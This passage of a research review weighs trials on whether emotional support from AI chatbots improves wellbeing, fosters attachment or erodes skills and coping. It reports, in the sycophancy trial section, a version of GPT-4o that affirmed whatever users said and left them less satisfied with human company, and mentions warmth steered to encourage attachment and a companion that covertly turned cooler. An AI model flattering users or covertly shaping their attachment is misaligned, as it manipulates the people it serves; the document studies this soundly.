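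This reply is convincing for ordinary stress, but the rule restores help only after an episode has gone badly. That is acceptable when the failure is one bad step in walking, but a single bad night could seriously harm a person in crisis. Wolbrecht and colleagues dealt with a milder version of this problem by limiting how quickly the robot withdrew its help. They asked pilot participants to stay completely passive and raised the rate of withdrawal until the robot could no longer bring the arm to the target. They then used a rate at which it still could, so that even a patient who stopped trying would complete the movement.

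For a chatbot, the floor could be full help whenever someone asks. The chatbot would gradually reduce only its unrequested prompts and the share of an exercise it does for the person, and it should tell them it is doing this. Withdrawing help secretly would fail the disclosure test, just as the companion that gradually became cooler did.

Even then, a developer needs to define demonstrated recovery, and falling use is a poor measure of it. A person who stops opening the app may have learned to cope, or may have given up on it and be doing worse than before. Under the robot's rule, a trial without error is a success, but a week without use is missing data. Better evidence would be an episode that the person got through alone and afterwards described as manageable.

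## Does relief in the moment improve people's lives over weeks and months?

Advocates of early action tend to expect that repeated relief will improve a person's life over time, while advocates of withdrawal suspect that it leaves the person no better off, or slightly worse at coping. This is the first factual question on which the four views disagree, and researchers have begun to test it in trials lasting from a few days to six weeks. Most of these trials used AI models that are now old, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, both from 2024.

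There is good evidence that chatbots provide relief in the moment. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot, by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt supportive. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used a support chatbot for 14 days and felt more positive after its guided conversations, but the study had no comparison group.

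The relief may not build up over time. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) reviews the week-long experimental study he co-wrote and concludes that the benefit recurred each day but did not accumulate. Such relief can still be worthwhile, since someone who feels less lonely for an hour every evening has seven better hours a week. The harder questions are whether the relief fades with repetition and what else changes in the meantime.

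### Five doses of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed answer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking behaviour, in which an AI invites a social bond through humour, simulated emotion or stories about itself, and used a steering vector to vary this behaviour precisely.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer until it produces a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

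new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant. They adjusted it until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely. The multiplier λ sets the strength and direction of this effect. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. The model is coldest at −1, behaves as usual at 0, and is warmest at +1.

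Telling a model to be warm would have been easier than steering it, but users can undo such instructions. When simulated users asked the AI to change its manner, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for steered models.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a steered version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined how strongly the model was steered, whether each person discussed personal matters or debated UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten people who started the trial completed it.

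At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Ratings of the warm AI fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people coming to like the cold AI more. People never rated the warm AI as more helpful than the cold one. The warm AI left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this effect also weakened over the month.

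Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues used as a measure of separation distress. This averaged six points higher with warm AI, and it rose over the month for everyone, more steeply for those with warm versions. Moderately warm AI (λ = 0.5) produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model scored about 0.28, already closer to that peak than to neutral.

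None of this improved people's emotional or social health. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties before and after the month. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health was 0.04 and could easily be due to chance.

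These results are precise, but they compare one AI with another. Everyone in the main trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial alone cannot show that talking to one has no effect. To test that, Kirk and colleagues used a second study of 1,506 people who had one conversation and returned a month later. Compared with them, people who had discussed personal matters every weekday were no better off, and those who had debated policy every weekday were slightly better off, by 0.09 standard deviations. People were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so this comparison is weaker than the rest.

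In the main trial, which assigned topics at random, personal conversations left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off emotionally than policy debates. The difference is very small: if you picked one person at random from each group, the policy debater would be better off about 52% of the time. Still, someone designing an AI confidant would hope for the opposite result. Kirk and colleagues interpret it to mean that the personal conversations did no harm but took time that could have gone to something better.

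### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction wanting can persist after liking fades, as when a smoker craves cigarettes they no longer enjoy much.

Kirk and colleagues looked for this divergence between liking and wanting in individuals. They fitted trend lines to each person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was (liking) and to their weekly separation distress (wanting). Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%, while another 14% had rising liking but falling wanting. For the remaining 23%, wanting rose as liking fell, which they treat as a possible sign of dependency forming.

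Warm AI made that last pattern more common, with one extra person showing it for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one (about four percentage points). The difference between people who discussed personal topics with warm AI and those who discussed policy with cold AI was larger, at one extra person for every 11 (about nine points). This second result is statistically much stronger and closer to real use, since people who confide in a chatbot are usually talking to a warm one.

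Participants were randomly assigned to an AI, so these increases are good evidence that a warm design pushes some people towards the pattern. But the pattern itself is weak evidence of addiction. It depends only on the direction of each line, so even someone whose ratings barely moved was placed in one of the four groups. "Wanting" was measured by a single question about sadness, asked four times, and the average rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People can also enjoy something less over time and still be sad to lose it without being addicted to it.

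The trial was also unlikely to reveal addictive behaviour. The researchers set the timetable and paid people to keep to it, so participants could not stay up late using the AI or try to give it up and fail. Clinical addiction involves carrying on despite harm, and the trial found no harm to health from warmth. Warmth also did not act like a drug dose, since people became less attached to the warmest version than to the moderately warm one. Kirk and colleagues think displacement describes their results better than addiction does: conversations that bring no lasting benefit may take time from sleep, exercise or friends.

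The results bear more directly on how companies develop chatbots. Developers often train models on people's preferences after a single exchange, when warmth is most appealing. A company that tested only first conversations would overestimate how much users will enjoy a warm chatbot in week four and miss their growing reluctance to give it up.

### Advice that people follow

A chatbot might improve someone's life by getting them to do something about a problem, even if its company brings no lasting benefit. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues tested this with 2,302 UK adults in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Most had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. A comparison group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

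Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who also received advice because GPT-4o offers suggestions on almost anything. Over 60% followed suggestions even when doing so would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups no longer differed, and wellbeing in both had returned roughly to its starting level. Giving the AI personal details about users made them slightly more likely to follow its advice and slightly improved their wellbeing at follow-up, but only to the level of the hobby group.

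People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group, so the difference doesn't show that the advice itself helped. Someone who is ready to make changes may both follow suggestions and feel better two weeks later, whatever the suggestions are.

People can feel a bit worse after a useful conversation about a problem, such as a frank talk with a doctor. But if the discomfort had been part of making progress, some progress should have appeared by the third week. One conversation may be too little to make a difference. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could not detect any benefit that both kinds of conversation shared.

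Repeated advice from an AI may affect how people see human advisers. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some versions of the AI had information about the user, either from a questionnaire or from earlier sessions. Users felt closer to the AI each day whether or not it had this information. Akbulut and colleagues also report that, by the end, people felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, except those whose AI used the questionnaire. The study measured attitudes, not wellbeing, and lasted only five days.

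*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. People whose version of GPT-4o affirmed whatever they said felt good after each conversation, but their mood was no better over the three weeks. They spent as much time with other people as before, but rated their satisfaction with real-world company at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral version.

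### Apps built to improve wellbeing

Those trials tested general-purpose models, some of them adjusted for the experiment. Designers of wellbeing products can fairly object that GPT-4o wasn't built to make users happier. Flourish, an app from a company of the same name, is built for that purpose. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks about the user's mood, talks with them briefly and then suggests an activity, such as taking a nature walk, complimenting someone or writing down three good things.

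In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to receive the app or join a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their resilience and sense of belonging rose, and their loneliness fell faster than the waiting-list group's. Mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships) declined among students on the waiting list but held steady among those with the app. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not change.

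This is the best result for a purpose-built system in any of these trials, and it came from only 5 to 20 minutes of use a week. Most of the effects were small and only just reached statistical significance, but six of the twelve main outcomes were significant, all in the app's favour, and chance alone would usually produce one at most. The outcomes overlap, so they are weaker evidence than six independent results, but chance is not a convincing explanation for all of them.

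Expectation is a better explanation. The students knew whether they had been given an app meant to help them or were still waiting for it. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from feeling supported. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The trial also ended at six weeks, while the students still had the app, so it cannot show whether the gains lasted.

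Trials of chatbots for people with mental health problems have the same limitation. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) of 32 randomised trials, which found that chatbots significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks. The evaluation of Therabot, a newer chatbot trained on dialogue written with experts, also ended at eight weeks, with people using it daily for the first four and as they wished for the rest. A second meta-analysis cited by Quan and colleagues found that chatbots reduced symptoms without improving overall psychological wellbeing.

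"No significant long-term effect" can mean that the benefit disappeared or that too few trials measured it. Because so few trials had long follow-ups, the second explanation is at least as likely. The pooled results therefore support using a chatbot to get through a bad month more than they support any claim about benefit or harm over the following year.

### Loneliness and human company

A chatbot that eases an evening alone may also replace a call to a friend, as in the earlier example of the lonely man. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the largest early trial to look at both effects, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to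 have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject they liked.

On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Voice users were a little less lonely than text users who spent the same time chatting, though this advantage faded among heavier users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones.

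The most widely repeated finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after accounting for how lonely and social they were at the start. However, the amount of time people spent talking to it was not randomly assigned. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and the data would look the same as if ChatGPT had made them lonely.

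De Freitas describes a 12-month study in which the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn examined whether turning to AI for company predicts later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. He counts it among the strongest work suggesting that chatbots may replace human company, but notes that it has no comparison group without AI. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used social chatbots more intensively saw other people less, and people who saw others less had lower wellbeing. The estimated effect of chatbot use on wellbeing through reduced contact was tiny, and early chatbot use had no clear direct link with later wellbeing.

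Experiments can separate cause from effect, and one found little harm or benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion Replika or playing word games. It found no overall change in loneliness, social health or relationships from using the chatbot. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, for better or worse. According to De Freitas, a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the companion. This suggests that companions are not addictive for everybody, although few of these participants had sought one out. With so few people, the trial could also have missed effects as large as those of Flourish.

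De Freitas describes another experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen stranger reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had first met face to face, which may have helped.

The newest trial instead removed AI from people who already used it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the others for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The trial ran from May to July 2026, so the models its participants gave up were much newer than the models used in the other trials.

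Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the other group. Participants in the two-week group also met more people in person, and the difference widened over the two weeks, while their working hours did not change. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. The groups did not differ in mood or broader wellbeing.

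Few of these people used ChatGPT for company, and 84% used it most often for productivity. Only about 8% said that without it they had turned to other people, for example by asking relatives for recipes or thinking through work problems with colleagues. If an assistant provides the recipe, the phone call to a parent may not happen. Of all participants, 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

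The result is provisional for several reasons. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they corrected for this. They had planned for a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the initial effect they found on loneliness. They also recruited only people willing to stop using ChatGPT for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. The effect persisted after people went back to ChatGPT, which is odd because usage records showed no clear difference between the groups by then. The two weeks may have restarted some habits of asking other people, but the trial did not test that.

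This finding is compatible with the relief that companions bring, but researchers who ask people how they feel just after a session will detect only the relief.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when one asks what each trial compared.

| Trial | Compared with | Time with the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions of the same AI | 100 to 200 minutes over four weeks | No difference in emotional or social health |
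| Luettgau and colleagues | Talking to the AI about hobbies | 20 minutes, once | No lasting difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Other versions of ChatGPT | About 150 minutes over four weeks | Small differences; heavy users lonelier |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | At least 210 minutes over three weeks | No overall difference |
| Cachia and colleagues | A waiting list | 30 to 120 minutes over six weeks | Small gains in wellbeing, none in symptoms |
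| Zhao and colleagues | One day without AI instead of 14 | Usual use, removed for two weeks | Less loneliness without AI, no change in mood |

The trials that compared one AI with another, or with an equally absorbing activity, mostly found no difference. The clearest gain came from a trial that compared an app with a waiting list. That is the easiest comparison to beat, because the gain can come from attention, novelty and hope as well as from the app's design. Such a trial is still useful to a college deciding whether to offer Flourish or nothing, since the college needs to know the effect of the whole package, but it doesn't show a designer which part works.

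A system's purpose probably matters too, though nobody has tested this directly. After a few minutes, Flourish directs users to an activity, often with another person. Replika is built for companionship, and its users were no better off than people playing word games. The useful distinction may therefore be between systems that lead to an activity away from the screen and systems that lead to more conversation. A trial that gave people Sunnie's conversations with and without the activities would be a cheap way to test this.

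The participants also differed in how much they stood to gain. The chatbot trials with the clearest short-term effects measured symptoms of depression and anxiety, and people with few symptoms have little room to improve. Most participants in the trials in the table came from the general population or an ordinary student body. An average effect can conceal a lonely minority who benefit a great deal or who suffer. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, but most of the trials were too small to examine such groups closely.

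None of these experiments assigned more than a few hours of AI use, spread over several weeks. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening reaches that total within a week and passes 350 hours within a year. Ethical rules make it hard to assign that much use, so almost all the evidence about heavy users comes from people who chose to be heavy users. The worry about harm is greatest for these users, and the evidence about them has the same self-selection problem as the example of the partner who moved out.

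I think the present evidence on general chatbots favours the sceptics, because repeated conversations about personal problems bring real but temporary relief, and there is no good evidence that they improve people's lives over time. It is still unclear whether purpose-built apps do. There is also little evidence of lasting harm. Most measured effects in either direction are around a tenth of a standard deviation, which an individual would hardly notice but which could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

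### The trial that would settle it

A decisive trial would enrol lonely or stressed people who want help, because the four views disagree about them. It would randomly assign them to a purpose-built app, a warm general assistant, an equally absorbing activity without AI, or no change. Participants would keep any app, assistant or activity they were given for six months, then go without it for three. Researchers would record mood several times a day. Every month, they would also record life satisfaction, time spent with other people, and recovery from bad spells without help.

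Each position implies a different result. If relief accumulates, life satisfaction should rise in the AI groups and stay up after the withdrawal. If relief is temporary, mood will improve on the days people use the AI and nothing else will change. If the AI takes the place of other people, time with friends should fall first and loneliness should rise some weeks later. If it weakens people's ability to cope without it, they will do worse in the three months after the withdrawal than in the months before the trial.

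The study would need about 1,570 people in each group, or about 6,300 across all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. Adjusting for people's scores at the start might halve these numbers.

Keeping a group away from AI would be harder than recruiting it. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults report using AI every day, so many people in the comparison groups would already have an assistant on their phones. The researchers would need to log that use, as Zhao and colleagues did, and pay people to limit it. They would also need to offer human support to anyone in crisis, in any group. The models would change during the nine months, so the researchers should either use one version throughout or record every update. The companies that run the large assistants could do most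 of this more cheaply than a university because they already test new features on random samples of users, though they would need to start asking those users about their friends.

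## When does reliance become harmful?

Wellbeing barely changed in most of those trials, but it can stay the same while a person loses something more specific, such as the ability to solve a problem alone or the habit of phoning a sister. The four views disagree again about such losses. Advocates of early action tend to see some reliance as acceptable in exchange for relief. Defenders of user control leave the judgement to the user, while advocates of withdrawal count a lost ability as a harm even if nobody complains about it.

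People use the word "dependence" for three different harms, and each needs its own evidence:

| Harm | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Loss of skill | People who had help do worse alone afterwards than similar people who never had it |
| Displacement | People spend less time with others, or on things they value, because they use the system |
| Distress at loss | People suffer when the system changes or disappears, beyond the return of the problem it was easing |

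Loss of skill, emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people can occur separately. A student who has a chatbot do the homework may get worse at algebra without becoming attached to the chatbot. A widower may grieve when he loses an AI companion, even if he still sees his friends as often as before.

### Help given, then removed

The best evidence on skill comes from experiments that give people help, take it away and then test them alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand students. It took place at a large high school in Turkey, where about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, a second used a tutor version of GPT-4 with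 added instructions to protect learning, and a third had no AI.

The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48%, and the tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer, raised them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. The tutor's users matched the students who had practiced without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but the tutor's users learned no more than classmates who had worked alone, so practice grades earned with AI were a very poor guide to how well students would do without it.

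Adults learning at work can lose out in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a code library that was new to all of them. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full solution. This group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored 4.15 points lower than the other half on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves.

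Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and grouped the AI users by their pattern of use. The patterns that involved handing over the writing or debugging of code had average quiz scores between 24% and 39%. Those that involved asking for explanations, or asking only about concepts, had averages between 65% and 86%. The AI group as a whole averaged about 51%, which implies an average of roughly two-thirds for the programmers without AI, so the people who used AI to understand the code seem to have learned no less than those who worked without it. But each pattern had only two to seven people, and they chose for themselves how to use the AI.

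*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also give up sooner after using AI. In the first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each answer, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. A second experiment repeated the test with better controls, and a third used reading comprehension.

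| Experiment | Solved alone: had AI / never had it | Skipped: had AI / never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The improved version deserves more weight than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak students with AI could reach three by copying. The exclusions removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group. In the improved version, they screened people with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

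People in the improved version who said they had mainly used the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. People who had ignored the AI solved 89%, although they had no more help than the comparison group. They evidently differed from the average participant, and people who asked for hints may have differed too, so the hints may not explain why they did better than people who asked for answers.

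Trials that assign people to hints avoid this problem. Besides the Turkish tutor, an older experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found that hints written by ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for no help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. How often they asked for help mattered less to their progress than whether they kept reasoning for themselves. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor designed to focus on strategy and reflection, and barred from giving answers, helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning.

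Participants in these studies used AI for between a few minutes and six hours. Liu and colleagues tested theirs immediately afterwards, so the loss might have disappeared by the next morning. For longer periods, there is only observational evidence. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records bore stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite contests. These contests may select people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale. It adds that records of AI use mostly capture the skills people already have, and much less about whether they are forming new ones.

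### From fractions to feelings

Someone who always asks a chatbot to calm them down gets less practice at doing it themselves, much as stroke patients make less effort when a robot moves their arm for them. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people give up sooner after AI help, and both could also apply to emotional distress. The first is that instant answers change people's idea of how long a task should take. If relief usually arrives within a minute, twenty minutes of ordinary worry may start to feel unbearable. The second is that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. Someone who has never got through a panic attack without help, for example, has little reason to believe they can.

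The comparison has limits. A chatbot can give a user the whole answer to a fraction problem, but a user who wants to feel calmer still has to do something with its reply. Turning to others is also a normal way of coping, and people don't usually think a woman has lost a skill because she calls her brother after a bad day.

In emotional support, the closest equivalent of a finished answer may be a verdict. Nguyen and colleagues analysed conversations with companion chatbots and found users asking whether they were overthinking a relationship worry, or whether their reaction was justified. Asking the user what helped last time is closer to giving a hint. If the results on tasks carry over to emotional support, getting verdicts should weaken people's own judgement, while being asked questions like this should not.

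Researchers could test this by assigning people to use one of the two kinds of chatbot, or none, for a few weeks. Everyone would then prepare a speech alone while the researchers timed how quickly they calmed down. Studies of fractions and coding tasks can't replace that experiment. Until experiments like it produce good results, the claim that AI comfort weakens coping is a reasonable guess.

### Dependence as users describe it

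Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 about their chatbot use, and 74 said they felt dependent. These 74 also filled in existing questionnaires on AI dependence, several of which draw on addiction research, and on average they disagreed with the statements. When asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access, they typically gave the lowest possible answer, as did the other participants.

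The questionnaires are of some use, since people who felt dependent scored higher than the others on many items. But they mostly cover craving and distress, while these young adults wrote about using chatbots constantly and for everything, saving time, and handing over their learning and decisions. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. One programmer had noticed their coding skills fading as they reviewed more code and wrote less. Another participant admitted turning to chatbots too quickly, despite knowing it would probably be better to do the work unaided.

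That last remark meets one of the tests of dependence set out at the start, because the user, on reflection, rejects the reliance. A scale built around withdrawal would not detect this, and neither would session length. People who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week, but the two groups did not differ significantly in session length.

Some participants described emotional reliance. One felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious, and another described someone who could no longer process emotions without AI. These accounts are good evidence of what worries people, but they don't reliably show that chatbots caused the problem, because anxious people may turn to chatbots more often. People may also use "dependent" loosely, as they do when they say they are addicted to coffee.

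### Overreliance and harm in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues look for possible signs of emotional overreliance in users' behaviour instead of relying on users' own labels. They list 14 behaviours, such as treating the AI as a real companion or claiming that it alone can meet one's needs. They separately list 35 harms, ranging from distress to divorce. Human coders checked for both in 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding conversations that were only role-play. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but harm linked to the AI appeared in only 12 (10.5%).

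The 63% figure needs careful interpretation. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, but coders applied that label to one user for asking a character about its life as a spy, which many people would call playing along. The behaviours were also concentrated in a few conversations, with five containing about 61% of all marked messages.

No single behaviour reliably accompanied harm. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that combinations matter, such as relying on the AI for comfort, deferring to its judgement and having nobody else to turn to. One woman was sad to be venting to an AI because she felt she had no one else. A man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking his name.

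The behaviours and harms overlap partly because "emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, so a message that shows one will often show the other. The two lists are still a clear improvement on scales that treat fondness for an AI as a symptom, because they allow for people who rely heavily on a companion without visible harm.

### Drifting into emotional use

Many people who confide in an AI didn't set out to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare the process to friendship at work, where two people collaborate, one mentions something personal, and a warm reply makes it easier to confide again. Someone who asks for help with a tense email may complain about the colleague who will receive it, and someone preparing questions for a doctor may reveal that they are frightened. According to company figures cited by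 Shi and colleagues, around 3% of conversations with general assistants involve emotional support, which still amounts to a very large number of conversations.

Shi and colleagues argue that each good experience with an AI makes people more likely to choose it next time. Their main evidence is another result from the 28-day ChatGPT trial with 981 people described in the previous section. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

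| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Not personal | Little change | Little change |

The researchers assigned topics at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. A month of purely practical conversation hardly changed anyone's preference (last row), which counts against the broadest version of the argument. The open-ended group is the best test of drift because nobody told its members to discuss personal matters, and their preferences still shifted.

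A change in preference does not show that AI has displaced contact with other people. Participants may have learned that the AI was a better listener than they expected, which would be a sensible reason to use it more. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that what people say they prefer may not match what they do. Stronger evidence of displacement comes from the trial in which people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others more often.

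Conversations with chatbots reveal little about whether chatbot use displaces contact with other people, because users rarely mention the phone calls they didn't make. Nguyen and colleagues found only one clear case in 114 conversations, but that doesn't show that displacement is rare.

Attachment can also grow without visibly weakening other relationships. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use an assistant for social or emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. This rise is less alarming given that one suggested activity was trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the AI. Milton and colleagues, who cite this study, note that participants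 largely maintained their relationships with people.

### When a companion changes overnight

In February 2023 the company behind Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play from its companions, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many ChatGPT users found colder than its predecessor. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article for Harvard's news service, describes a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper in which De Freitas and his colleagues used these two updates as natural experiments. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each change.

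The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

These are percentages of posts, and upset people post more. Members of such forums are probably also unusually heavy users, as De Freitas points out, and a word like "depressed" in a post is not a diagnosis. But negative posts nearly tripled on the Replika forum around a change that users had not chosen, and that timing makes it hard to argue that unhappy people merely happened to be using the app.

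For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people in China who were emotionally involved with an AI. Of these, 33 described bad reactions when it was unavailable or lost its memory, and 25 described losing shared history in terms of grief or traumatic separation. These proportions don't show how common such reactions are among ordinary users, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with strong bonds and one question asked how they would feel if their entire chat history disappeared. The researchers then built a questionnaire that includes separation anxiety, but they don't treat a bond with an AI as healthy or unhealthy in itself.

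Their neutrality seems right. People grieve for friends and dogs, and the grief doesn't show that the relationship was bad for them. De Freitas likewise says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but he warns that a company can hurt attached users by changing its product. Distress after an update is therefore a real harm and evidence about the company's conduct and the user's exposure to it, but it doesn't prove that relying on the AI was harmful before the update.

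### Addiction and its critics

Some researchers go further and speak of AI addiction. In a 2025 critique cited by Milton and colleagues, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. The worry is that researchers take the symptoms of drug addiction, reword them for chatbots, and then find that enthusiastic users have a disorder. For example, a person who reports needing chatbots to be available may simply rely on them for work, as an accountant relies on spreadsheets.

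Much of the evidence supports critics of the addiction label. The young adults who called themselves dependent mostly denied feeling what an addict would feel. Kirk and colleagues found that some users wanted an AI more while liking it less, but even this is weak evidence of addiction. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite research describing withdrawal, relapse and disrupted sleep among some users. Those cases justify concern for a minority, but they don't justify diagnosing every daily user with addiction.

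Heavy reliance can be harmful even if the critics are right, because none of the three harms requires addiction. The Turkish students did worse in the exam without craving GPT-4. Many of the Replika users who grieved may have had normal control over how much they used it.

Calling harmful reliance "addiction" also affects the remedy, because the obvious response to addiction is to limit hours of use. A limit would not help a student who copies twenty answers a day, spending a minute on each, and it could hurt a housebound woman whose long conversations don't interfere with the rest of her life.

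### A test for harmful reliance

A better test starts from a particular loss. Reliance is harmful if all of the following are true:

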